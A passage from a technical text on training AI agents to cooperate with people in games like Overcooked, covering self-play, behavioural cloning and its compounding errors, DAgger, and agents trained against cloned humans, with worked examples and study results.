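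A neural network doesn't store a separate choice for each state, so there is no direct way to set its starting habits in a few of them. Observationally augmented self-play (OSP), the method Lerer and Peysakhovich propose, adds an imitation term to the training objective instead. In effect, each simulated player *i* maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

*J*ᵢ is the player's expected reward, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, *D*ᵢ is the part of the data that records player *i*'s actions, and λ sets the weight of imitation. The first term trains the player to do well with its simulated partners, and the second moves all the players towards the group's observed behaviour. In theory, a constant λ could create false equilibria like the one among the five players, but gradually reducing λ to zero can avoid this. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at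 1 and saw no sign of the problem.

OSP was tested in three games in which players do not always share rewards. In the first, ten agents drive around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. Twenty observations, two per driver, were enough for OSP to learn the correct convention and join nine drivers who already followed it. Cloning from the same observations did not produce a good driver.

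The second game requires a shared language. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so two agents trained separately almost never understand each other. Cloning was enough to train a good speaker, which only has to learn one symbol for each landmark. It failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move around, while OSP succeeded with relatively few observations.

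The third game is a Stag Hunt. Two agents on an 8 × 8 grid can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. An agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing, so early in training, before either can hunt reliably, collecting plants scores more on average. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt. Agents trained by OSP with a moderate number of observations of hunters often did, and they outscored even pairs that had trained together by self-play, because the observations led them to a better convention than they were likely to find alone.

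Cloning fell short in these games because the clones had too little data, which is not why it failed with the two pots. A perfect copy of a driver who follows the convention would be a perfect driver. OSP avoids the data problem by using observations to choose the convention and practice to learn the skills. But all its test partners were trained agents, so the experiments don't show whether real people are close enough to an equilibrium for the method to work with them.

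Carroll and colleagues differ from Lerer and Peysakhovich on this assumption. They allow for people who play suboptimally and are not in any equilibrium, so they use imitation only to build the human model and train their agent only for reward. The two-pot example shows why the assumption matters. When the cooks must use different pots, there are three equilibria. In one, the first cook goes left and the second goes right. In another, they do the reverse. In the third, both choose at random with equal odds. The person who goes left 70% of the time fits neither of the first two, because each assigns zero probability to a move the person sometimes makes. A search for the equilibrium that best fits the data would therefore select the random one, and an agent that played its part would succeed half the time. That is better than the copy's 42% but well below the 70% available to an agent that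 responds to the person by always going right. OSP doesn't search this way, and its softer imitation term might do better.

### When the person adapts

Real people adapt to what their partner does, but so far we have assumed that the person plays the same policy regardless. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one particular route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way. The people noticed this and learned to move out of the way.

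If *h*<sub>π</sub> is the policy that a person settles into with an agent that plays π, the designer should be looking for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,h_\pi)\quad\text{instead of}\quad \max_\pi J(\pi,h)$$

and the two can have quite different solutions. Suppose the cooks must use different pots, but the team earns 2 points when the AI takes the left pot and the person the right, and only 1 when they are the other way round. The person starts out going left 70% of the time. From the second round on, they know the agent's habits and choose whichever pot earns the team more on average. Over ten rounds, the expected totals are:

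| Agent | First round | Each later round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, the best response to the person's starting habit | 0.70 | 1.00 | 9.70 |
| Copy of the starting habit | 0.63 | 1.40 | 13.23 |
| Always left | 0.60 | 2.00 | 18.60 |

The order reverses after the first round. The best response to the old habit locks the team into the poorer arrangement, because the person adapts to it by always going left. The copy goes left often enough that the person learns to go right, so it ends up ahead of the best response. An AI that always goes left looks worst at first but turns out best. The payoffs were chosen to produce this reversal, and a person may be slower to learn or less willing to give way. But the example shows that a fixed best response can do worse than plain imitation even when the designer has perfect data about the person.

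Training with a clone gave a smaller advantage over self-play when agents were paired with real people than when they were paired with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is partly because people adapt. Unlike the proxy, people can learn to work around a self-play agent's odd habits. This helps an agent trained with a clone less, because its habits need less working around. That agent also can't learn to take advantage of people's flexibility, since the clone it practised with never adapted. The researchers offer this explanation as a guess, and the experiment did not separate adaptation from other differences between people and the proxy.

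One way to restore the original inequality is to let *h* depend on the game's history so far. The person's way of learning is then part of the policy, and a best response to it may include teaching the person which pot to use. Carroll and colleagues suggest modelling people with networks that have a memory, or with an explicit account of how people learn. Such models are hard to train on recordings of two people playing together, because these show how people adjust to other people but not how they adjust to an agent that always takes the left pot.

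## How small copying errors grow during joint play

Even a perfect copy of a person gives up the difference between *J*(*h*, *h*) and what a best response would earn. A real clone *c* also makes mistakes in copying, so its total shortfall has two parts:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,h)-J(c,h)=\underbrace{\left[\max_\pi J(\pi,h)-J(h,h)\right]}_{\text{cost of copying perfectly}}+\underbrace{\left[J(h,h)-J(c,h)\right]}_{\text{cost of copying badly}}$$

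The second part can be large even for a clone that is almost always right, because each mistake changes the situations the clone faces next.

### From one wrong move to the next

A clone learns from situations that people reached. Suppose people in some kitchen almost always carry a finished soup straight to the serving area, but the clone sets one down on a counter. The records contain very few examples of a soup on that counter, so the clone's next prediction is less reliable, and a second mistake may lead to a situation that people never reached. This is distribution shift, caused here by the clone's own actions.

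The first mistake can have an ordinary cause. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a network too limited to reproduce the demonstrator's decisions, too few demonstrations, chance events in the environment, and human demonstrators who are inconsistent or react too slowly.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a game lasts *T* moves, each move can cost the team at most 1, and the person always makes the same move in a given situation. Let ε<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the clone gets move *t* wrong in the situations that the person reaches at that point, and let ε be the average of these probabilities over the game. Until its first mistake, the clone meets only situations that the person would have met too, so the first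 mistake falls on move *t* with probability at most ε<sub>t</sub>. In the worst case, the clone then loses that move and every later one, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 moves. Adding up over the game gives

$$\text{extra loss}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;\varepsilon T^2$$

If the clone always got straight back on track, each mistake would cost one move and the expected loss would be only εT.

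Take a clone that errs on 1% of moves in a game of 65 moves. If it recovers at once, it loses 0.65 moves on average. If it never recovers, it stays on track to the end with probability 0.99<sup>65</sup>, or 52%, and loses about 17.5 moves on average. Longer games widen the difference:

| Moves in the game | Chance of no mistake | Average loss, recovers at once | Average loss, never recovers | εT² |
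|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 52% | 0.65 | 17.5 | 42 |
| 130 | 27% | 1.3 | 58 | 169 |
| 400 | 2% | 4 | 303 | 1,600 |

The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every mistake happened on the first move. In a scored Overcooked game, which lasts 400 steps, the bound exceeds the number of moves and so gives no information. The quadratic growth is real, though. Doubling the game from 65 to 130 moves more than triples the loss of a clone that never recovers from a mistake.

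### What recovery requires

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound that covers the cases in between. Let *u* be the largest extra loss that one wrong move can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the total extra loss is at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the clone's error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. If a mistake adds five moves and the error rate is 1%, the 65-move game loses at most 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 moves.

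So the loss is proportional to *T* only if the game allows a competent player to undo the mistake and the clone is still accurate after making it. Ordinary cloning measures accuracy only on the human records, so it provides no evidence about the second condition.

In Overcooked, a person can usually undo a mistake within a few steps by picking up the misplaced onion or walking around the other chef. The clones kept walking into each other, even though the situation was recoverable, until Carroll and colleagues added a random move. Mistakes can be worse in Hanabi, where a third wrong card gives the team a score of zero that even an expert couldn't reverse.

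### When the length of the game matters less

For over a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to avoid plain cloning in long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra argue that much of the dependence on *T* came from how earlier work analysed the method. The older argument bounds the error rate per move and then multiplies by the number of moves. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a game. In the 65-move example, this probability is 48%. A departure can lose at most all 65 moves, so the expected loss is at most 0.48 × 65, or about 31 moves.

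The theorem concerns how many recorded games it takes to bring that 48% down. Write *R* for the largest possible total score, *n* for the number of recorded games and |Π| for the number of policies that the model could represent. For a demonstrator who always makes the same move in a given situation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(h,h)-J(c,h)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The formula treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. It doesn't include *T*, although *R* may grow with *T*. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how small the error becomes after training on *n* complete games, each of which gives the clone *T* moves to learn from.

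The result holds under conditions that human team play meets only in part:

| Condition | Cloning people in cooperative games |
|---|---|
| Training minimises the logarithmic loss | Met: this is the usual cross-entropy loss |
| The same parameters serve every step of the game | Met: one network plays the whole game |
| The model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly | Doubtful: people remember and adapt, while the usual clone sees only the current state |
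| The range of the total score does not grow with *T* | Met in Hanabi, where the maximum is 25, but not in Overcooked, where more time means more soup |
| The demonstrator never varies their move in a given situation | Not met: people go either way around Coordination Ring |

The last two conditions affect only how mild the dependence is. If the score can grow with every move, the loss grows in proportion to *T*, still better than *T*². If the demonstrators vary their moves, the loss shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it can take four times as many games instead of twice as many. When both happen, the number of games needed may again rise with *T*² in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general, though fewer games are needed when single moves have limited consequences.

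The third condition is more troubling because if even the best policy the model can represent sometimes disagrees with the person, the resulting loss can again scale with *T*. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss prevents this only when the best available policy is close to the person's by a stricter measure. A clone without memory has this problem when it is trained on pooled play from people who always keep left and people who always keep right.

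Small datasets are a further problem. Each Overcooked clone in 2019 learned from only about 15 single-player records. With *n* = 15 and δ = 5%, the formula allows a loss of more than twice the maximum score, even with only two candidate policies. Constants in such theorems tend to be larger than necessary, so cloning may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that with so few records.

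The supporting experiments were also very different from human play. Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy other networks of the same architecture, so the model could always represent the demonstrator. Longer tasks did not significantly increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. The loss rose with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer strings needed a more complex demonstrator.

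### A partner who reacts

All these bounds assume that the clone faces the same environment as the demonstrator did. In a team game, that environment includes the partner, and people may respond to an AI in ways they seldom respond to each other. They may wait to see what it will do, give up on a shared plan or start doing both jobs. The clone then meets unfamiliar situations even if it has copied the demonstrator without error.

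A human partner can also reduce the damage, for example by picking up and serving a soup that the clone put down in an odd place. Simulations of two clones leave out this kind of help. If each clone errs on 1% of its 65 moves and neither can recover from the other's mistakes, the pair gets through without a mistake only 27% of the time and loses about 29 moves on average. The same clone might do better with a patient person. A low score with a human proxy may therefore understate how useful an imitation agent would be to people, or overstate it if real people cause the clone to make more mistakes than the proxy does.

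### Value gap and regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, separate copying errors that matter when everyone behaves as expected from those that appear when someone doesn't. They study a mediator that recommends actions to a group, such as a navigation app that has learned from the routes an earlier version recommended. Let σ be the learned recommendations, *E* the expert's, and *J<sub>i</sub>* the expected reward of agent *i*. The value gap compares them when everyone obeys:

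$$\max_i\,[J_i(E)-J_i(\sigma)]$$

The regret of a set of recommendations is the most that any one agent could gain by departing from them while the others obey:

$$\mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\varphi}\,[J_i(\sigma,\varphi)-J_i(\sigma)]$$

where φ is that agent's way of departing. The regret gap is 𝓡(σ) − 𝓡(*E*). If the value gap is zero, obedient drivers do as well as they did with the old app. If the regret gap is zero, drivers also have no more reason than before to ignore it.

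Cloning the joint policy of the whole group gives a value gap of order ε*T*², as with a single agent. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the value gap is zero but the regret gap grows in proportion to *T*. The expert's recommendations keep everyone on one path, and the learner matches every action on that path. If one agent leaves it on the first step, the group reaches a state absent from the demonstrations. The expert would know how to respond there, but the learner has to guess, and the agent that left can benefit from a bad guess for the rest of the game. More data from the original path would not reduce the regret gap.

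In a cooperative game where all players share one reward, a partner who departs from the usual play to score more also raises the team's score. Large regret is therefore not dangerous in itself, and the danger comes instead from departures that people make out of habit, by accident or because they don't know the convention. The relevant loss is the team's score with the expert's response to the departure minus its score with the clone's, or *J*(*E*, φ) − *J*(σ, φ). This loss depends on the same missing information about unvisited states.

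Suppose a clone copies every recorded move correctly, but 10% of new partners open a 65-move game in a way that no recorded player did. If the clone then gets all 64 remaining moves wrong, it averages 6.4 wrong moves per game across all new partners. The classical bound would predict zero, because the clone makes no errors on the recorded games.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, examine when demonstrations are enough for cloning in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and the demonstrators play an equilibrium. They measure success by the Nash gap, which is zero only if neither player could gain by changing policy. Their bound for cloning contains a coefficient that compares how often each state arises in the demonstrations with how often it arises when a player switches to a best response to the clone. If the switch leads to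 states the demonstrations never show, the coefficient is infinite. They also prove that for every method that learns only from stored demonstrations, there is a game in which the gap stays constant however many demonstrations the method receives, even if it is also given the game's exact rules.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds that a finite coefficient computed from the demonstrators' own policies isn't enough either. An opponent may make a move that sensible opponents avoid because an equilibrium player would punish it, and the learner has not seen how to punish it. The paper's setting is competitive, but newcomers to a cooperative game can also easily make moves that experienced pairs avoid.

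*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) includes a fully cooperative example in which two players move among three states and share every reward. The demonstrators earn an average of two-thirds of a point per step. Another pair of policies visits each state exactly as often but uses the wrong actions to get there, and loses one point per step. An imitation method that matches only how often the demonstrators visit each state could learn those policies. Behavioural cloning avoids this particular failure because it copies actions.

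They also find a favourable case. If each demonstrator's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever the others do, a small cloning error guarantees a small Nash gap. For *n* players and a discount factor γ, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here 1/(1 − γ) stands in for the game's length, so the bound again grows quadratically with length, but it goes to zero as the error does. Few coordination problems have dominant policies. In a corridor, for example, the best side to take depends entirely on which side the other cook takes. A more general version of the theorem adds a term for how much a player's best response changes when the others' policies change slightly. If everyone in the corridor keeps left, left remains the best response until the other cook strays more than half the time, so small copying errors do not change it. If the cooks must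 use different pots and both choose at random, even the slightest lean by one cook towards a pot completely changes the other's best response. By this reasoning, a clone is a safer teammate where people share a firm convention.

Bergerault and colleagues also show that computing the smallest gap compatible with a given copying error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, even when the game is fully known, so an efficient general formula is unlikely. The results assume that the demonstrators are in equilibrium, which ordinary people playing Overcooked may not be. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) still describes the theory as relatively underexplored.

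### Cues that accompany an action

A clone can also fail through causal confusion, in which it bases its action on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem and reported evidence of it in natural imitation settings, but tested its remedy only in simpler synthetic ones.

The previous action is a common misleading cue. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) explains that successive actions in demonstrations are highly correlated, so a standard clone that can see the last action learns to copy it. For example, a cook might alternate between waiting for 20 steps and working without pause for 20 steps, going back to work when the soup is finished. A rule that predicts the cook will keep doing the same thing is right 95% of the time on the recordings, even though it ignores the soup. In use, the rule keeps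 waiting once it has started, and never serves a soup.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom of causal confusion as low loss on recorded data but poor performance in use. Causal confusion therefore makes the error rate ε a poor guide, because ε can fall on recorded data while the error rate in the clone's own games rises.

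This may be part of why Niemantsverdriet's clones with five steps of history did worse than the ordinary clone, though overfitting would also explain it. Some of these cues remain even without the history. For example, the direction a chef faces reveals something about its last move. The partner's behavior provides more cues, because two experienced people often react to the same event. If both turn when the soup is ready, a clone may learn to fetch a dish whenever its partner turns, and then fetch one at the wrong moment when a different partner turns for some other reason.

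Several remedies aim to identify the true causes. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the original proposal learns policies for many possible sets of causes, then uses targeted interventions to find the right set. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action, so it can work entirely from stored data. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the clone towards what mattered to them. None of these methods was designed for a partner whose behaviour is itself the misleading cue.

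### Correcting the clone with DAgger

A more direct answer to distribution shift is to collect human decisions in the situations that the clone reaches. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, an expert plays and a clone learns from the recording. The clone then plays, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The designer adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats the process, finally keeping the clone that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the turns so that a weak first clone doesn't fill the dataset with situations that later clones will never reach.

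After enough rounds, the method guarantees a loss of order *uT*ε, where ε is the lowest average error that a single policy could achieve on the situations collected. Ross and colleagues tested the method in a racing game with a human expert, and in Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

The amount of work depends heavily on who provides the labels. With unlimited play in each round, the number of rounds needed in theory grows roughly in proportion to *T*. Taken literally, with one 400-step game per round, that would mean 400 rounds and 160,000 labels for one Overcooked kitchen. At two seconds per label, this is about 89 hours of work, whereas all the human recordings from 2019 contain less than four hours of play. A real project might stop after far fewer rounds, but people label much more slowly when judging someone else's paused game than when playing, which produces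 six or seven labels a second without extra thought.

In team play, the situations a clone reaches also depend on its partner, so each round needs someone to play with the latest clone as well as someone to label its moves. A simulated partner would be cheaper, but real people may not lead the clone into the same situations. Tang and colleagues extend DAgger to cover every way an agent might depart from the recommendations, but Freihaut and colleagues note that the number of possible departures grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut and colleagues propose two methods that avoid this growth, but under their guarantees, halving the target gap multiplies the number of expert queries by 16 for one method and 256 for the other.

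*R2BC* (2025) reduces the number of people needed by having one person demonstrate for one agent at a time while the other agents act on their own. In simulation, this did about as well as DAgger without requiring a human for every agent or one expert who could direct them all. The other agents are still learning, so their imperfect play exposes the demonstrator to more varied situations. For human-AI teams, the equivalent would be to record people playing with the current clone, which would at least show how they respond to its mistakes.

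Whether querying the expert is worth the labour depends on why the clone fails. Foster and colleagues prove that when the model can represent the demonstrator exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, querying brings no general improvement over cloning with the logarithmic loss. Querying can help a great deal when the demonstrator is hard to represent. In one of their two-step examples, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first move is simple to correct. Cloning needs a huge dataset to learn the pattern, while DAgger quickly learns the correction. Human play may often be like this, since it is hard to predict which way someone will walk around a kitchen but fairly easy to carry on from either side. However, human labels can reduce only the losses caused by copying errors, not those that would remain even with a perfect copy.

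## Training an agent against a cloned human

Even a very accurate clone is only about as good a teammate as a person of the kind it copies. An agent trained with the clone as a practice partner does not have that limit. The usual method, called best response to a behavioural clone (BR-BC), uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to do as well as possible when paired with the clone. Carroll and colleagues call their version PPO_BC, and Strouse and colleagues call theirs behavioural cloning play.

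### Practising with a frozen clone

The designer first fits a clone *c* to human play, then freezes it while the agent trains. If the clone kept learning too, it would adapt to the agent, and the pair could develop their own conventions, as in self-play.

The clone's moves then become part of the environment. Suppose the game goes from state *s* to state *s′* with probability *P(s′ | s, x, y)* when the agent takes action *x* and its partner takes action *y*. With the clone in the partner's seat, the agent faces a one-player game in which

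$$P_c(s'\mid s,x)=\sum_y c(y\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,x,y)$$

The other chef's next step is now a chance event with fixed odds, so any single-player reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for the best response. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. To speed up learning, they also gave the agent small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and lifting a soup out with a dish. These rewards shrank to zero during training, so by the end the agent was rewarded only for delivering soups.

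Training with the clone from the start went wrong in most kitchens. A competent clone can cook and serve by itself, and since the two players share the reward, a beginner beside it earns points for doing nothing. The agents settled into this and never learned to cook. So Carroll and colleagues began with self-play, where there is no competent partner to lean on, and then shifted gradually to the clone:

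| Kitchen | Self-play only until step | Clone only from step |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Counter Circuit | 1 million | 4 million |
| Coordination Ring | 2 million | 6 million |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1 million | 7 million |
| Forced Coordination | No self-play | The start |

The share of training with the clone rises linearly between the two points. At 1.75 million steps in Cramped Room, for example, the agent's partner is a copy of itself half the time. Forced Coordination didn't need the self-play stage because neither chef can serve a soup alone there, so an agent that leaves the work to its partner earns nothing.

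The agent trains for millions of steps with a partner fitted to about 18,000 steps of human play, so it has plenty of time to find the partner's flaws.

The set-up also limits what the agent can learn about people. The clone has no memory, apart from the rule that frees it when it is stuck, so the best response to it needs no memory either. A BR-BC agent can react to where the other chef is standing, but its training doesn't reward it for noticing that a particular chef always goes clockwise.

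### Results with a simulated partner

Carroll and colleagues compared BR-BC with the imitation agent and with two kinds of agent trained without human data, one by self-play and the other by population-based training. In each round, the population-based method trained every pairing of three agents, then replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best and randomly altered some of the copy's training settings. Each type of agent then played with the human proxy in all five kitchens. The scores are averages over 100 games of 400 steps, and the error bars reflect five training runs.

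The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with partners trained the same way. With the proxy, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match even the imitation agent. BR-BC outperformed both. The imitation agent's scores tended to fall between theirs and BR-BC's, though Carroll and colleagues don't claim that this held in every kitchen.

The "gold standard" agent, which was trained with the proxy, helps to explain these scores. It earned less with the proxy than self-play agents earned with each other, as expected with an imperfect partner. BR-BC came closer to the gold standard than the self-play agents did, and the remaining gap came from the difference between the clone used in its training and the proxy used in the test. The imitation agent scored far below the gold standard. In these kitchens, an agent could therefore gain a lot by responding to its partner instead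 of copying people, at least if it had the right model of its partner.

Another possible explanation for BR-BC's success is that a clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent practising with it sees a wider variety of situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because population-based training is also supposed to make agents robust and it didn't help. Planning agents, which can work out a move from any state, also showed the same broad trend. Neither piece of evidence is very strong, since a population of three offers little variety and the planners had other problems. Carroll and colleagues allow that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost score, and Strouse and colleagues later beat BR-BC with varied partners and no human data.

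### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues ran a study with 60 people in which each participant played with only one type of agent (self-play, population-trained or BR-BC), and nobody played with an imitation agent. Every participant played all five kitchens in the same order that the team had used when recording human pairs. One reviewer of the paper worried that a fixed order lets learning carry over from one kitchen to the next. That makes it hard to compare the kitchens, but it affects the comparison between agents less, because the order was the same for all of them.

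BR-BC scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of its two rivals in the other two. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, showed that the type of agent affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). After correction for multiple comparisons, BR-BC was significantly better than self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The test pools the kitchens, so it supports an average advantage, not one in every kitchen. The same reviewers' page includes a complaint that the error bars in the submitted draft overlapped in all but two kitchens.

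These results exclude 41 games: 15 with population-trained agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with BR-BC. If each person played each kitchen once, that is about one game in seven. In some of the 41, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In the others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. When Carroll and colleagues included these uncooperative games, BR-BC still beat population-based training (p < .01), but its advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). They report F(2,250) = 4.10 with p < .01 for the overall effect of agent type, which looks like an error, because that F corresponds to a p-value of about .02.

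A study of cooperation can reasonably exclude people who weren't trying to cooperate. However, the team identified these people's games by inspecting them, and one of the two main comparisons depends on excluding those games. The evidence that BR-BC beats population-based training is firmer than the evidence that it beats self-play.

The advantage was also smaller than in simulation. Human adaptation may be one reason. Another is that people played with slightly different agents from those behind the simulated scores. After the study, the team found better training settings and reran the simulations with them, but did not repeat the study.

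The case against imitation with real people rests on BR-BC outscoring human pairs, so it applies only to the kitchens where that happened. Carroll and colleagues name Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, and suggest that both the clone and the reinforcement learning worked well there. In the other seat of Asymmetric Advantages, the reinforcement learning went badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner despite the self-play stage. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they blame the weaker results on the clone, which was a very poor model of people.

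### How accurate the clone has to be

A short argument shows how the quality of the clone limits BR-BC. Suppose that, for every policy π the agent might adopt, the team's expected score with the clone is within δ of its expected score with the person:

$$|J(\pi,c)-J(\pi,h)|\le\delta$$

Let *a* be the best response to the clone and *a\** the best response to the person. Then

$$J(a,h)\;\ge\;J(a,c)-\delta\;\ge\;J(a^*,c)-\delta\;\ge\;J(a^*,h)-2\delta$$

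The first and third steps replace the person with the clone or the clone with the person, and each loses at most δ. The second step holds because *a* does at least as well with the clone as any other policy does. The trained agent is therefore within 2δ of the best possible teammate for this person. If reinforcement learning falls ε short of the best response to the clone, this gap may grow to 2δ + ε.

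Subtracting the score of a human pair from both ends gives

$$J(a,h)-J(h,h)\;\ge\;\left[\max_\pi J(\pi,h)-J(h,h)\right]-2\delta$$

The bracket is the most that any agent could gain over a human pair. If this gain exceeds 2δ, BR-BC is guaranteed to beat a perfect copy of the person. Otherwise, it may still win but isn't guaranteed to. An actual clone is easier to beat if it plays worse than the person, because the comparison is with *J*(*c*, *h*) instead of *J*(*h*, *h*).

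In the example of two cooks who must use different pots, if the clone's probability of going left is off by ten percentage points, any policy's success rate with the clone is within ten points of its success rate with the person, so 2δ is 20 points. When the person goes left 70% of the time, the possible gain over a perfect copy is 28 points, so BR-BC is guaranteed to beat the copy. When the person goes left 55% of the time, the possible gain is only 5.5 points, and the guarantee no longer holds.

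The factor of two is needed because the loss can come close to 2δ. Suppose the person goes left 70% of the time and the clone 49%, so δ is 21 percentage points. The best response to the clone is to go left every time, which succeeds with the person in 30% of rounds, while always going right would succeed in 70%. The team loses 40 points, and the bound is 42.

In Overcooked, the clone's accuracy at predicting moves can't guarantee a small δ. Suppose the clone's action probabilities differ from the person's by only 0.1% in every situation. Over 400 steps, the chance that they choose different moves at least once can be 33%, and everything after that point may go differently. The resulting bound on δ is a third of the maximum score. The true error is probably much smaller, since most odd moves in a kitchen do little harm, but finding out requires having people play.

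People can also measure just part of it. The loss from practising with the wrong partner is at most

$$\underbrace{\left[J(a,c)-J(a,h)\right]}_{\text{score with the clone that people don't deliver}}+\underbrace{\left[J(a^*,h)-J(a^*,c)\right]}_{\text{score with people that the clone hides}}$$

A designer can estimate the first bracket by comparing the agent's training score with its score in a user study. The second bracket stays unknown because it involves the ideal policy *a\**, which nobody has.

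### How training exploits the clone's mistakes

The first bracket tends to be large because training selects the policy that scores highest with the clone, and a policy can score well by relying on something the clone does and people don't.

Suppose a clone always steps aside when another chef walks straight at it, because the recordings contained few standoffs. An agent that takes the short route and pushes through scores 200 with the clone but 120 with a person who doesn't step aside. An agent that takes the long way round scores 180 with either partner. Training selects the first agent because it scores higher with the clone, so the human team scores 60 points less than it would with the second agent. This would happen even if the clone were accurate with nearly every other policy, because training looks for the policy that scores highest with the clone, and here that score comes from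 the clone's error.

Carroll and colleagues anticipated that reinforcement learning would exploit clones' unreliability in unfamiliar situations. They suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the clone on the new games. This applies the idea behind DAgger to the partner, without the slow work of having people label data. But each new agent may exploit a new weakness, so one round of recording is unlikely to be enough. Another remedy is to penalise the agent for straying far from human play, which leaves it less room to exploit such weaknesses.

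The planning agents failed more abruptly. Carroll and colleagues could test them in only two kitchens because planning takes so much computation. One planner worked out the ideal moves for both chefs, made its own first move and planned again after seeing what the other chef did. Paired with a copy of itself, it outscored the self-play agents, but with the proxy it scored far below the gold standard, apparently in large part because it expected the other chef to move with perfect efficiency. The second planner predicted its partner's moves from a model. When that model was the clone, the planner got stuck in loops that often lasted for the rest of the game, so it earned little or nothing.

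The loops came from wrong predictions combined with a lack of randomness. To keep the search manageable, the team made the planner, the clone and the proxy each always choose the same action in a given state. If the planner waits for the proxy to move out of the way and the proxy stays put, the state doesn't change, so the planner makes the same wrong prediction and waits again. It never treats the proxy's failure to move as evidence that the prediction was wrong. BR-BC did much better even though it practised with a clone trained on the same data, probably because a partner that sometimes acts at random lets the agent experience many outcomes and seldom leaves it stuck for long.

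People who adapt add to the second bracket. In the earlier ten-round game, the team does best when the AI always takes the left pot, because the person learns to go right. A clone that copied the person's starting habit perfectly but never adjusted would give these totals:

| Agent | Ten rounds with the clone | Ten rounds with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Always left | 6.0 | 18.6 |

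BR-BC would go right every time, and the team would miss almost half of the available points. The loss does not come from exploitation, and the agent even scores higher with the person than it did in training. A user study that compared only those two scores would suggest that the agent was doing well. Because the clone never adjusts, the agent cannot learn from any amount of practice with it that going left would earn more points with the person.

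### Hand-written tests and several clones

If an agent finds the clone's weak spots during training, its average score with another clone is a poor way to detect the damage. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried testing agents with people, but people differed so much that learning anything would have taken a huge sample. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, they instead borrowed the software engineering practice of writing small tests for unusual inputs.

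Each of their tests puts an agent in a particular situation in Overcooked where the right move is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent makes it within a time limit. There are three groups:

- In tests of unusual states, the agent might find a cooked soup on a counter and have to deliver it, or start out holding an object that is no use to anyone.
- In tests of unusual partners, the agent might be standing in the way of a chef who insists on delivering a soup, and have to move.
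- In tests that call for memory, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's jobs.

Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times in four new kitchens. They had recorded 28 to 31 human games for each kitchen. None of their trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planner with a simple model of the other player's intentions passed 86% of the tests in the first group, 95% in the second and 75% in the third. The 75% is odd because the planner has almost no memory, while the trained agents had networks with memory.

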